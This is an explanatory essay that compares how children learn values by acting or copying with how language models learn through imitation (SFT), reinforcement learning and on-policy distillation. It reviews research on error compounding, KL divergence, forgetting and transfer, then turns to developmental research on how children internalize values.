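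Copying matters most where the right way to act is the way other people do it. A raised eyebrow means surprise in some places because people there use it that way, and a child couldn't discover this by experimenting alone. Greetings, rituals and turn-taking are similar, although a child can find out from other people's reactions whether she has got them right. Rules about sharing and honesty look more like these customs than like walking, except that breaking them can also hurt someone, which a child may discover for herself. Sutton's denial that children learn by copying is therefore weakest for the kind of learning most relevant to values.

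## Why would training on one's own outputs change what is learned?

Children learn a great deal both by acting and by copying. If a girl who grabs a toy truck and her brother who watches her learn the same lesson, then which of them grabbed it makes no difference to their values. Machine-learning theory gives some reasons to expect the lessons to differ. A learner that trains on its own actions practices recovering from its own mistakes and can keep habits that were already fine, but it can't learn a behavior it never tries.

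### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a developer wants a program to steer a kart in a racing game, so she records a good player and trains the program to copy him. The player stays near the middle of the track, so every example shows what to do there. Eventually the program makes a small mistake and drifts toward the edge. It has no examples of what to do at the edge, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its examples.

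Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bounds on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be how often the imitator departs from its teacher, averaged over the situations that the teacher gets into. Pure copying then adds at most this many mistakes:

> T² · ε

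With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the worst case is 100² × 0.01 = 100 errors, so an imitator that matches its teacher 99% of the time on the teacher's path could still get every step wrong when acting on its own.

This is an upper bound, and most tasks fall below it. An imitator can still reach it, because the 1% is an average across steps. The imitator might always get the first step wrong and the other 99 right, but if that first mistake sends the kart off the track for good, all 100 steps go badly. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which each output depends on the one before. If a row of lights should alternate between red and green, for instance, one slip makes every later light wrong until a second slip restores the pattern. With a 1% chance of a slip at each light, their formula gives about 29 wrong lights out of 100.

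Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with what he would have done there. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the program on everything collected so far, and repeats. The bound becomes

> u · T · ε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the largest total loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same 100 steps is one mistake.

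If one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, however, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. So practice on one's own path helps most when the learner can recover from mistakes. A 1% error rate may also be harder to achieve on the learner's path, which includes the edges of the track as well as the middle.

DAgger uses no reward, since the expert shows the learner what to do. Its advantage over pure copying therefore comes from training on the learner's own actions, and on-policy distillation should have the same advantage.

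Pure copying can do better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the older analysis scores each action as right or wrong, whereas SFT normally uses the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the teacher's action. Summed over a whole sequence, that objective penalizes the learner for making any part of the teacher's behavior unlikely. They assume that the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner can represent that teacher exactly and uses one policy throughout. The errors of pure copying then grow in proportion to T, and correcting the learner on its own path can't improve on this without further assumptions.

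People who write text are a different kind of teacher, because they don't finish the same sentence the same way every time. Foster and colleagues show that when teachers vary, the gap between the teacher's performance and the copier's can grow with T², unless the learner can recover from mistakes. They also think that correcting the learner on its own path probably helps in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

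A language model may be able to recover from its mistakes, since it can write that its last step was wrong and try again, or undo an edit when working on a program. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because a model can't delete a token once it has written it. Demonstrations that contain no mistakes give a model no examples of recovering from them.

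### Staying close to existing behavior

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. A and B are right, and C is wrong. For the girl who wants her friend's truck, A might be asking for a turn, B offering a swap, and C grabbing it.

One way to get rid of C is to sample many answers from the model, keep only the right ones, and refit the model to those. Five out of six of the kept answers are A, so the new probabilities are 0.83 for A and 0.17 for B. Another way is to train the model to copy a teacher. If the teacher always answers B, the model has to learn to answer B every time.

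KL divergence measures how far each of these takes the model from where it started:

> KL(new ‖ old) = the sum over answers y of new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) )

Refitting to the model's own right answers multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, 1/0.6, so the divergence is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats. Copying the teacher raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 1, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

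| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL (new from old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Refit to its own right answers | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Copy a teacher who always says A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Copy a teacher who always says B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, of all the models that are always right, the closest to the old model is the one refitted to the old model's own right answers. In this example, removing C raises the combined probability of A and B from 0.6 to 1, which by itself moves the model 0.51 nats from the old one. Any change to the five-to-one ratio between A and B adds to that distance. The girl can stop grabbing and otherwise carry on as before, mostly asking and sometimes swapping. If she copies a brother who always offers a swap, she also has to give up asking, which was fine.

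Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest successful policy that the model can represent. Their theorem requires the possible policies to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also available. Real neural networks don't generally satisfy this. The proof also treats training as repeated rounds of filtering and refitting, whereas ordinary RL takes small steps. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, those steps raise A's score faster than B's because A comes up more often, so the model drifts toward always saying A. This is still much closer to the old model than always saying B, but the model loses some of its variety.

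The comparison also depends heavily on the teacher. If the teacher said A five times out of six and B otherwise, the model would end up with the same distribution as it would from training on its own right answers. If B were the only right answer, RL would also have to move the model the full 2.30 nats. Training on one's own outputs has the advantage when several behaviors are acceptable and the teacher uses one that the learner rarely uses.

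### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence has a direction because it averages over the answers of only one of the two distributions. Researchers usually name the directions relative to a target, the distribution that training moves the model toward. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model often gives an answer that the target rarely gives.

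SFT minimizes forward KL because its examples come from the target. When the teacher always says B, forward KL starts at 2.30 and falls to zero as the probability of B rises to 1. A and C don't appear in the calculation, so their probabilities fall only because the total must stay at 1.

RL minimizes reverse KL if its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the old model, as Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives. Write r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is then

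> average r − β · KL(model ‖ old)

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is the old model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. With a reward of 1 for A and B, a reward of 0 for C, and β set to 1, the target probabilities are 0.67 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.20 for C. A weaker penalty brings them closer to 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Many recent training recipes leave the penalty out. The equivalence with reverse KL then no longer holds exactly, but Lambert notes that sampling from the model itself still favors solutions close to it.

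These definitions suggest that SFT should preserve old abilities better than RL, because minimizing forward KL spreads the model over everything in the target, while minimizing reverse KL lets it cover only one part. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple simulation in *Retaining by Doing*. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks of a probability distribution on a line, and measured how much the policy overlapped with each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

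When the policy's distribution had one peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL, as intuition suggested. By the time overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the distribution had two peaks, overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly at all under reverse KL. Forward KL took probability away from the old peak to cover the new task, whereas reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one in place. A language model does many different things, so it probably resembles the policy with two peaks, and experiments on real models mostly find that RL causes less forgetting.

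It isn't settled why a small divergence should protect abilities the new task doesn't use. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), which averages over the old model's answers, but their proof concerns KL(new ‖ old). In the example with A, B and C, refitting has a smaller divergence than copying B in both directions. KL(old ‖ new) becomes infinite when the new model gives zero probability to an answer the old model could give, but if each method leaves a probability of 0.01 on every answer it would have eliminated, KL(old ‖ new) is 1.18 nats for refitting and 3.20 nats for copying B.

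### Behaviors the learner never tries

RL can reward only what the model actually does. Suppose the right response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001. The chance that it turns up at least once in n tries is

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

NVIDIA trained a recent model with 16 tries per prompt, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). If a model gives the right response once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 1.6% chance of giving it at least once in 16 tries, and it would need 693 tries for a 50% chance. If none of the tries is right, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A demonstration raises the probability of the right response straight away, however rare it was. Similarly, a girl who never thinks of offering a swap can't find out that it works, but she could pick up the idea by seeing her brother do it once.

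Rare successes are still much better than none. Out of a thousand prompts like this one, about 16 would produce a success on each pass through the data, and each success would count heavily because the other 15 tries at that prompt failed. If the prompts have something in common, these successes may be enough for learning to start.

RL can't strengthen an action that the model has effectively no chance of taking. *RLVP* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the computer reports that the write succeeded but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt contained the rule, and every method that relied only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. The paper concludes that imitation has to supply such a step before reward can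 strengthen it.

Researchers disagree about how much this limits RL in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. RL seems mostly to have made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, though they also seem to have lost some rarer solutions. Imitating a stronger teacher, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

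More recent evidence is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that a base model already solved 85% of the physics problems that its RL-trained version solved. But in a controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model never solved the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, and after RL it solved them reliably within 16. These results may differ because RL can take a model well beyond what it could solve before when easier problems teach it parts of the solutions to harder ones.

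When a model's own attempts rarely succeed, adding randomness doesn't help much. *POPE* (2026) describes RL on problems that a small model could rarely solve. Even after long training, only about 6% of them had ever produced a reward, and encouraging the model to vary its choice of tokens made little difference. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes mixing expert solutions into the model's own reasoning and training on the result before RL begins, so that the model sometimes succeeds during RL.

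### Can a learner teach itself anything new?

There is a more basic objection to the idea that practice on one's own outputs helps. Suppose people compare pairs of responses, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which response they will prefer. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and using it to score the language model's own responses doesn't add any. So the developer should be able to do just as well by training the language model directly on the comparisons.

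*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches give the same result under idealized conditions, the most important being that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same preferences. In practice, the results differ. Swamy and colleagues trained two versions of a model to summarize posts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. One version was trained on the original pairs of summaries. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Both versions had the same starting point and number of updates. A separate model then judged their summaries against ones written by people. The version trained on the original pairs won 49.7% of the time, and the version trained on its own summaries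 won 56.1%.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging is often easier than producing. It is easier to tell whether a summary covers the main points than to write one that does, so a reward model can learn to judge from fewer examples. RL then searches for a policy that scores well under this simple reward model, and can ignore policies that no simple reward model would score highly.

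Suppose, for example, that there are ten prompts with four possible answers each, which gives about a million ways to choose one answer per prompt. Each comparison at best halves the options, so finding the right combination takes at least 20 comparisons. If people's preferences follow one of eight simple rules, such as "shorter is better", three comparisons could be enough to find the rule, which then determines the answers. In this case, the learner makes better use of the information people already gave it but gains none from its own outputs.

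Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also found evidence against five other explanations, though they don't claim to have ruled them out completely.

This explanation applies only when judging an output is easier than producing one. When the task was to write a two-word summary, training on the model's own outputs raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. It didn't help at all when the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden summary written by a person. To score that accurately, a reward model would need enough information to produce the hidden summary itself.

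The reward model also has to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones. Neural networks seem to do this, but if they didn't, there would be as many possible reward models as policies, and training a reward model first wouldn't help. RL also has to find the policy that the reward model scores highest, which it may not do if the model never tries the necessary behavior. And people's preferences may not fit any single scoring rule. If one group of raters prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

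The objection is weaker when the score comes from what happens in the world. When a program fails its tests or a friend cries, the learner gets information that was not in any dataset. But this information comes from the outcome, so the girl's brother also gets it when he hears the crying.

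## What have experiments on models shown about skills and knowledge?

In theory, a learner that trains on its own actions should get practice at recovering from its own mistakes and keep more of its existing habits. Researchers have tested both ideas, first on programs that play video games and later on language models. Most of these experiments measure the transfer and retention of skills and factual knowledge rather than values, because answers are much easier to check.

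### A program that watches another program play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the kitten carousel experiment to software. Two programs learned the same Atari game. Only the active program played during training, and both programs learned from the record of its moves and scores, in the same order and with the same learning rule. The passive program played only in tests, which were not used to train it.

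Across 57 games, the passive program generally played much worse than the active one. Inattention can't explain the difference, because a program, unlike a kitten, processes all the data it receives.

The trouble seems to come from moves that the active program rarely made. Each program estimates how many points each possible move will lead to, then makes the move with the highest estimate. If the active program overestimates jumping, it jumps, loses points and lowers its estimate. But if only the passive program overestimates jumping, the record contains few jumps to correct it, so it keeps jumping at the wrong moments in every test. On average, the two programs rated different moves highest in more than three-quarters of the situations that the active program got into.

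Ostrovski and colleagues then tried an even more favorable setup. They copied a program that already played well, froze the original, and trained the copy on games the original went on to play. At first, the copy was learning from exactly the moves it would have made, but it still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games. As soon as the copy began to change, it could make mistakes that the original never made, and nothing in the data corrected them. So the data has to keep up with the learner's policy as it changes, not just match the policy it started with.

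The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive program's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. Giving the passive program better information also closed most of the gap. In that case, it learned to reproduce the active program's estimates for every move, including moves the active program hadn't made. The adults in the block experiment could likewise learn from tests that someone else had chosen.

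SFT doesn't train a language model to estimate the value of responses it might have given, so it can't go wrong in quite this way. But a language model can still encounter situations that its training data didn't cover.

### Changing the rules of a task

The best-known comparison of SFT and RL on language models, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), tested transfer by teaching a Llama model two tasks and then changing the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, answering with compass directions during training and with "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt included the new rule each time, so the model only had to follow it.

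Chu and colleagues gave both versions of the model some SFT, then trained one with more SFT and the other with RL, using equal amounts of computation. They also tested whether the skills transferred to new images, by changing the color of the cards or moving the routes from New York to other cities.

| Test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
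| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new color | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score. The largest drop was in text-based navigation, where SFT reduced single-step accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, about what a model would score if it answered "northeast" whatever the prompt asked for.

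RL's gains on the new card values were small, though, and they depended on how many chances the model had to revise its answer. A checking program identified the errors in each answer, and the model could then try again. RL raised the score by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round. This fits the idea that practice at recovering from one's own mistakes is valuable, but RL on single answers may not transfer nearly as well.

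RL also needed the initial SFT. Without it, the base model's answers were so long and rambling that the checker couldn't reward any of them. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had been given far too much SFT, RL couldn't recover the lost transfer, and the model kept applying the old rule.

### Imitation that transfers

"SFT memorizes" became a popular summary of these results, but more recent work suggests that whether SFT memorizes depends heavily on the demonstrations and the training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 math problems with correct solutions written by a stronger model. The solutions included that model's long reasoning, with its false starts, checks and changes of approach.

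After one pass through this data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at math, little better at other kinds of reasoning, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. But after eight passes, the model had also improved considerably at programming and science. Its scores on many tests fell and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

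Ren and colleagues then varied the demonstrations. The table gives the same model's scores on competition math, programming and graduate-level science.

| Training data | Math | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Math with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems with short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
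| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Training on the short human solutions, which varied in quality and often skipped steps, made the model worse at everything in the table. It got better at everything when trained on long reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game. Countdown contains almost no science, so the model probably learned a way of working that transferred, such as checking an answer and going back when it is wrong.

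This is imitation, but it provides part of what on-policy training is supposed to, because these demonstrations were full of mistakes and recoveries. The mistakes weren't the student's own, but they were apparently similar enough to be useful. Ren and colleagues got similar results with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, which had learned to reason largely through RL. A student can benefit from its teacher's trial and error, much as a young seal hunter can benefit from his elders' experience.

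The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. It kept producing long answers, but its reasoning didn't improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning instead of the method. The same training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

SFT did better than RL on all five reasoning tests in a direct comparison that used the same base model, problems and number of updates. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total amount of computation differed and RL's results depend on the design of the reward. The SFT model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the RL model did not. Still, imitation doesn't always lack whatever makes RL transfer well in the card game.

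### How much each method forgets

The evidence on retention is more consistent. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (the MMLU test), or playing Countdown. They compared RL with SFT, which used correct responses from a much larger Llama model. They then measured how much performance fell on the other two tasks, and on math and two safety tests. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

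| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

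Both models improved more at following instructions with SFT than with RL, but they always forgot much less with RL. When Llama learned general knowledge through SFT, it gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tasks. With RL, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Taking smaller steps during SFT reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with more passes through the data.

Some of this forgetting may be reversible. In a separate test, a judge preferred Llama's conversational answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. Two passes through Countdown's arithmetic puzzles probably did not erase all of the model's conversational ability. The model may instead have started treating every request like a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt,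 restored abilities that seemed lost.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned math, chemistry or the use of software tools, and in a robot model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare SFT and RL at equal skill on the new task. RL left older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached the same skill only by losing some of them. On the chemistry task, SFT's trade-off between the new skill and older abilities was much the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

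They also compared the internal activity of the trained and original models on random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means that a trained model represents the paragraphs just as the original does, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. So SFT had changed more about the model than its style of answering.

### What causes the difference

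Models trained with RL might forget less because they learn from their own responses, or because RL also makes bad responses less likely. To find out which, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

- Ordinary RL used the model's own answers, both right and wrong.
- A simpler form of RL also used the model's own answers but ignored the wrong ones. This amounts to SFT on the model's correct answers, with new answers after every update.
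- SFT used correct answers from another model.
- A method called SimPO used correct answers from another model along with incorrect ones, and trained the model to favor the correct ones.

Models trained with the simpler form of RL forgot roughly as little as those trained with ordinary RL, and models trained with SimPO forgot roughly as much as those trained with SFT. Using the model's own answers therefore greatly reduced forgetting, whereas learning from wrong answers had little effect on it.

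Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing RL's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with an older form of RL, which doesn't compare each answer with the model's other attempts, usually learned less but still forgot far less than models trained with SFT.

### When someone else's answers work just as well

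Despite these comparisons, a small experiment in *RL's Razor* suggests that a model doesn't have to act for itself to keep its old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit. An image of a 6, for example, could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognizing clothing.

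This task has many completely correct solutions. In one version of SFT, the network learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which was correct but quite different from what it did before. RL rewarded any correct label, so the network could mostly keep its earlier behavior, and it forgot less.

Then Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the ideal labels, the ones that would make the network always right while changing its behavior as little as possible. A network trained on these labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with RL. They also trained a fresh copy of the original network on the labels given by an RL-trained one, and it matched RL. Both networks imitated supplied answers and did as well as or better than a network that had tried things for itself, so the results depended on which answers a network ended up giving.

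The equivalent result for language models is slightly weaker. Chen and colleagues used SFT to train a new model on responses that another model had produced during RL. The new model learned a little less and forgot a little more than the RL-trained model, but it forgot less than a model trained with ordinary SFT. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit from a record of another model's practice, provided that both models had the same starting point.

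It also matters when the training data is produced. Chen and colleagues compared three schedules. When a model answered all the questions once before training and then had SFT on its own correct answers, it forgot a lot. When it wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it reached about the same skill as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. RL, which samples new answers at every update, was the most reliable.

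It is odd that a model forgets so much when trained on its own saved answers, because the ideal labels in the digit experiment follow the same proportions as the original network's correct answers, and they worked better than anything else. One possible reason for the difference is that there are only ten digits, so a set of saved labels can closely match how the network tends to answer. A language model could answer a question in an enormous number of ways, and Chen and colleagues saved at most five of them. SFT keeps making those five more likely even after the model has learned to answer correctly. With fresh answers, the updates toward different correct responses mostly cancel out once nearly all of the model's answers are correct.

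Measurements of how far the models moved support this. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions, its KL divergence from the original was 61.1 after SFT on the larger model's answers, 52.4 after SFT on its own saved answers, and 2.6 after RL. SFT on its own saved answers moved it almost as far as SFT on the larger model's. The copied Atari program had the same problem, since its data also came from a policy it was no longer using.

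### Does distance explain forgetting?

In the digit experiment, distance from the original model predicted forgetting for both SFT and RL, as it should if staying close to that model is what matters. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance as the KL divergence from the original network, using only the new task. SFT and RL fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Other measures predicted forgetting much less well, such as how far the network's weights had moved (R² of 0.34 to 0.58) or how much its internal activity had changed (about 0.5).

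For language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71, and Chen and colleagues found a still weaker relationship. Across their two smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. As expected, RL had both the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. But KL divergence often failed to predict which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, training on its own saved answers produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9).

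The two studies measured somewhat different things, and Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the rule probably leaves something out, since it fits a tiny network almost perfectly but language models only moderately well. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves say that nobody has shown how a large shift on the new task damages old abilities, and that the rule may not hold for the largest models.

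RL's protection against forgetting also has limits. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with two peaks on a line, the policy trained with RL began to forget as they moved the new task further from anything it already did. Learning a skill unlike anything the model already does may therefore disrupt old abilities, whatever the training method.

### Own responses without a reward

Because on-policy distillation uses the model's own responses but no score, it can show whether RL's score is necessary. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed a version in which the model is its own teacher.

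Suppose a model has to choose the right software tool for a user's request, and a developer has an example of a good response. She shows the example to one copy of the model, the teacher, and asks it to respond in its own way. The other copy, the student, sees only the request and writes a response. The teacher corrects this response token by token, as in other on-policy distillation.

This works only if seeing the example improves the teacher without changing it too much. On the tool task, the original model chose correctly 42% of the time without an example and every time with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with ordinary SFT.

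Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on tool use, science questions and medical questions. They found that a model trained with self-distillation learned more than one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and kept nearly all of its other abilities. When a single model learned the three tasks one after another, self-distillation let it keep each skill while it learned the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

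The method could also teach facts that the model could not have discovered by trial and error. Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's pretraining. After SFT on questions about the articles, the model gave completely correct answers to 80% of new questions, compared with 89% after self-distillation. They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid that year. The model got 80% of these right after SFT and 98% after self-distillation.

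The most useful comparison for separating the effect of acting from the effect of the training signal keeps the teacher the same. On the tool task, Shenfeld and colleagues also had the teacher write the responses and trained students to imitate them, either with ordinary SFT or by matching the teacher's probabilities at every token. Both methods worked better than SFT on the original examples, but worse than training on the student's own responses. So part of the benefit came from having a teacher close to the student, and part came from using the student's own responses. This was only one task, and the comparison measured how well the students performed, not how much they forgot.

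The results also weaken the explanation that on-policy training protects old abilities because RL minimizes reverse KL. The derivation behind self-distillation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. Forward KL trained the student to cover the tokens the teacher might produce at each position, as in SFT, but the student had generated the preceding text itself. Whether the student generates the text it trains on may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

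With self-distillation, some forgetting remained, and training took about four times as long as with SFT. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with SFT, apparently because it wasn't good enough at learning from an example in its prompt, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter one seven points better. The method also had trouble with large changes, such as getting a model to reason step by step when it didn't already. Students sometimes began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", though they had been given no text. They had picked this up from the teacher, so a model that practices on its own responses can still learn a teacher's bad habits.

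### Whose actions, and what kind of signal

The experiments cover all four combinations of whose actions the learner trains on and what kind of signal it gets. RL, which scores the model's own responses, and self-distillation, in which a teacher corrects them, both cause little forgetting. SFT on another model's responses causes a lot, and adding information about which of those responses were wrong, as SimPO does, hardly helps. The passive Atari program also failed, even though it saw the score for every move. Retention therefore depends on learning from one's own actions, whether or not the feedback is evaluative.

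Forgetting seems to depend on how close the training data is to what the model would do now, not strictly on whether the model produced it. A model's own answers from before training caused a lot of forgetting, while answers from a related model trained with RL caused little. The model's own fresh responses are the easiest way to ensure that the data is close, but someone else's can work if they are similar enough. By the same reasoning, the girl's brother could copy her and keep his other good habits, as long as she behaves much as he already does.

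Results on transfer are mixed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred very poorly in the card game and the navigation task, but what models learned from long math demonstrations with visible mistakes carried over to programming and science. In the math experiments, the content of the demonstrations and the student model's ability mattered at least as much as whose actions they were.

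## When do children come to hold a value as their own?

Values are harder to measure than skills or facts, because good behavior can have several causes. A girl who leaves her friend's truck alone while her mother is in the room may care about her friend, or she may only want to avoid a scolding. Developmental psychologists look at what she does after her mother leaves. They say she has internalized a rule if she follows it when no one is watching and she expects no reward or punishment. Internalization in this sense is a kind of transfer from supervised to unsupervised situations, and if the test comes weeks later, it also involves retention.

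A simple theory of learning from consequences has trouble explaining internalization. If the girl stopped grabbing only because she was scolded for it, she should start again once the scoldings stop.

### Threats and explanations

The psychologist Martin Hoffman contrasted two ways the mother could respond. She could take the truck away, shout, or threaten to cancel a treat, which he called power assertion. Or she could point out that the friend is crying because the girl took his truck, which he called induction. Hoffman thought power assertion makes a child think about her angry parent and how to avoid getting caught, while induction makes her think about the friend, so she feels sorry for him and guilty about what she did. He also suggested that children remember an explanation longer than they remember who gave it, so the idea eventually seems to be their own.

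Both methods attach a consequence to the girl's own action. Power assertion adds a new consequence unrelated to trucks, whereas induction draws her attention to one that has already happened. Hoffman thought explanations need some pressure to work, because otherwise a child may not listen. But too much leaves the child too frightened or angry to take them in.

In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class seventh-graders whose mothers often used induction and seldom power assertion tended to show more guilt and consideration for others. The pattern was weak for fathers and in working-class families. In *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, Gershoff combined many studies and found that physical punishment was associated with more immediate compliance but less moral internalization.

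It is hard to tell what causes these patterns. Grusec (2019) points out in *How Values Are Learned* that harsh parents may make children aggressive, aggressive children may drive their parents to harshness, or the two may share genes that make both aggressive. She also notes that researchers can't easily assign parents to different kinds of discipline at random.

Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, revised Hoffman's contrast. They argued that no technique works best for every child and every misdeed, and that internalization takes two steps. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. She is more likely to accept it if the parent's reaction seems appropriate, if she wants to agree with the parent, and if the value feels like something she came up with herself. A long explanation can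 fail at the first step because the child loses track of it. A smack might get the message across but not lead her to accept it.

Grazyna Kochanska, who studies how conscience develops, replied in *Beyond Cognition* (1994) that this account seems to suit older children and adolescents best. She added that research on younger children should pay more attention to their emotions. Grusec and Goodnow answered in *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* that their model also covers emotions and applies to preschoolers.

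### The forbidden toy

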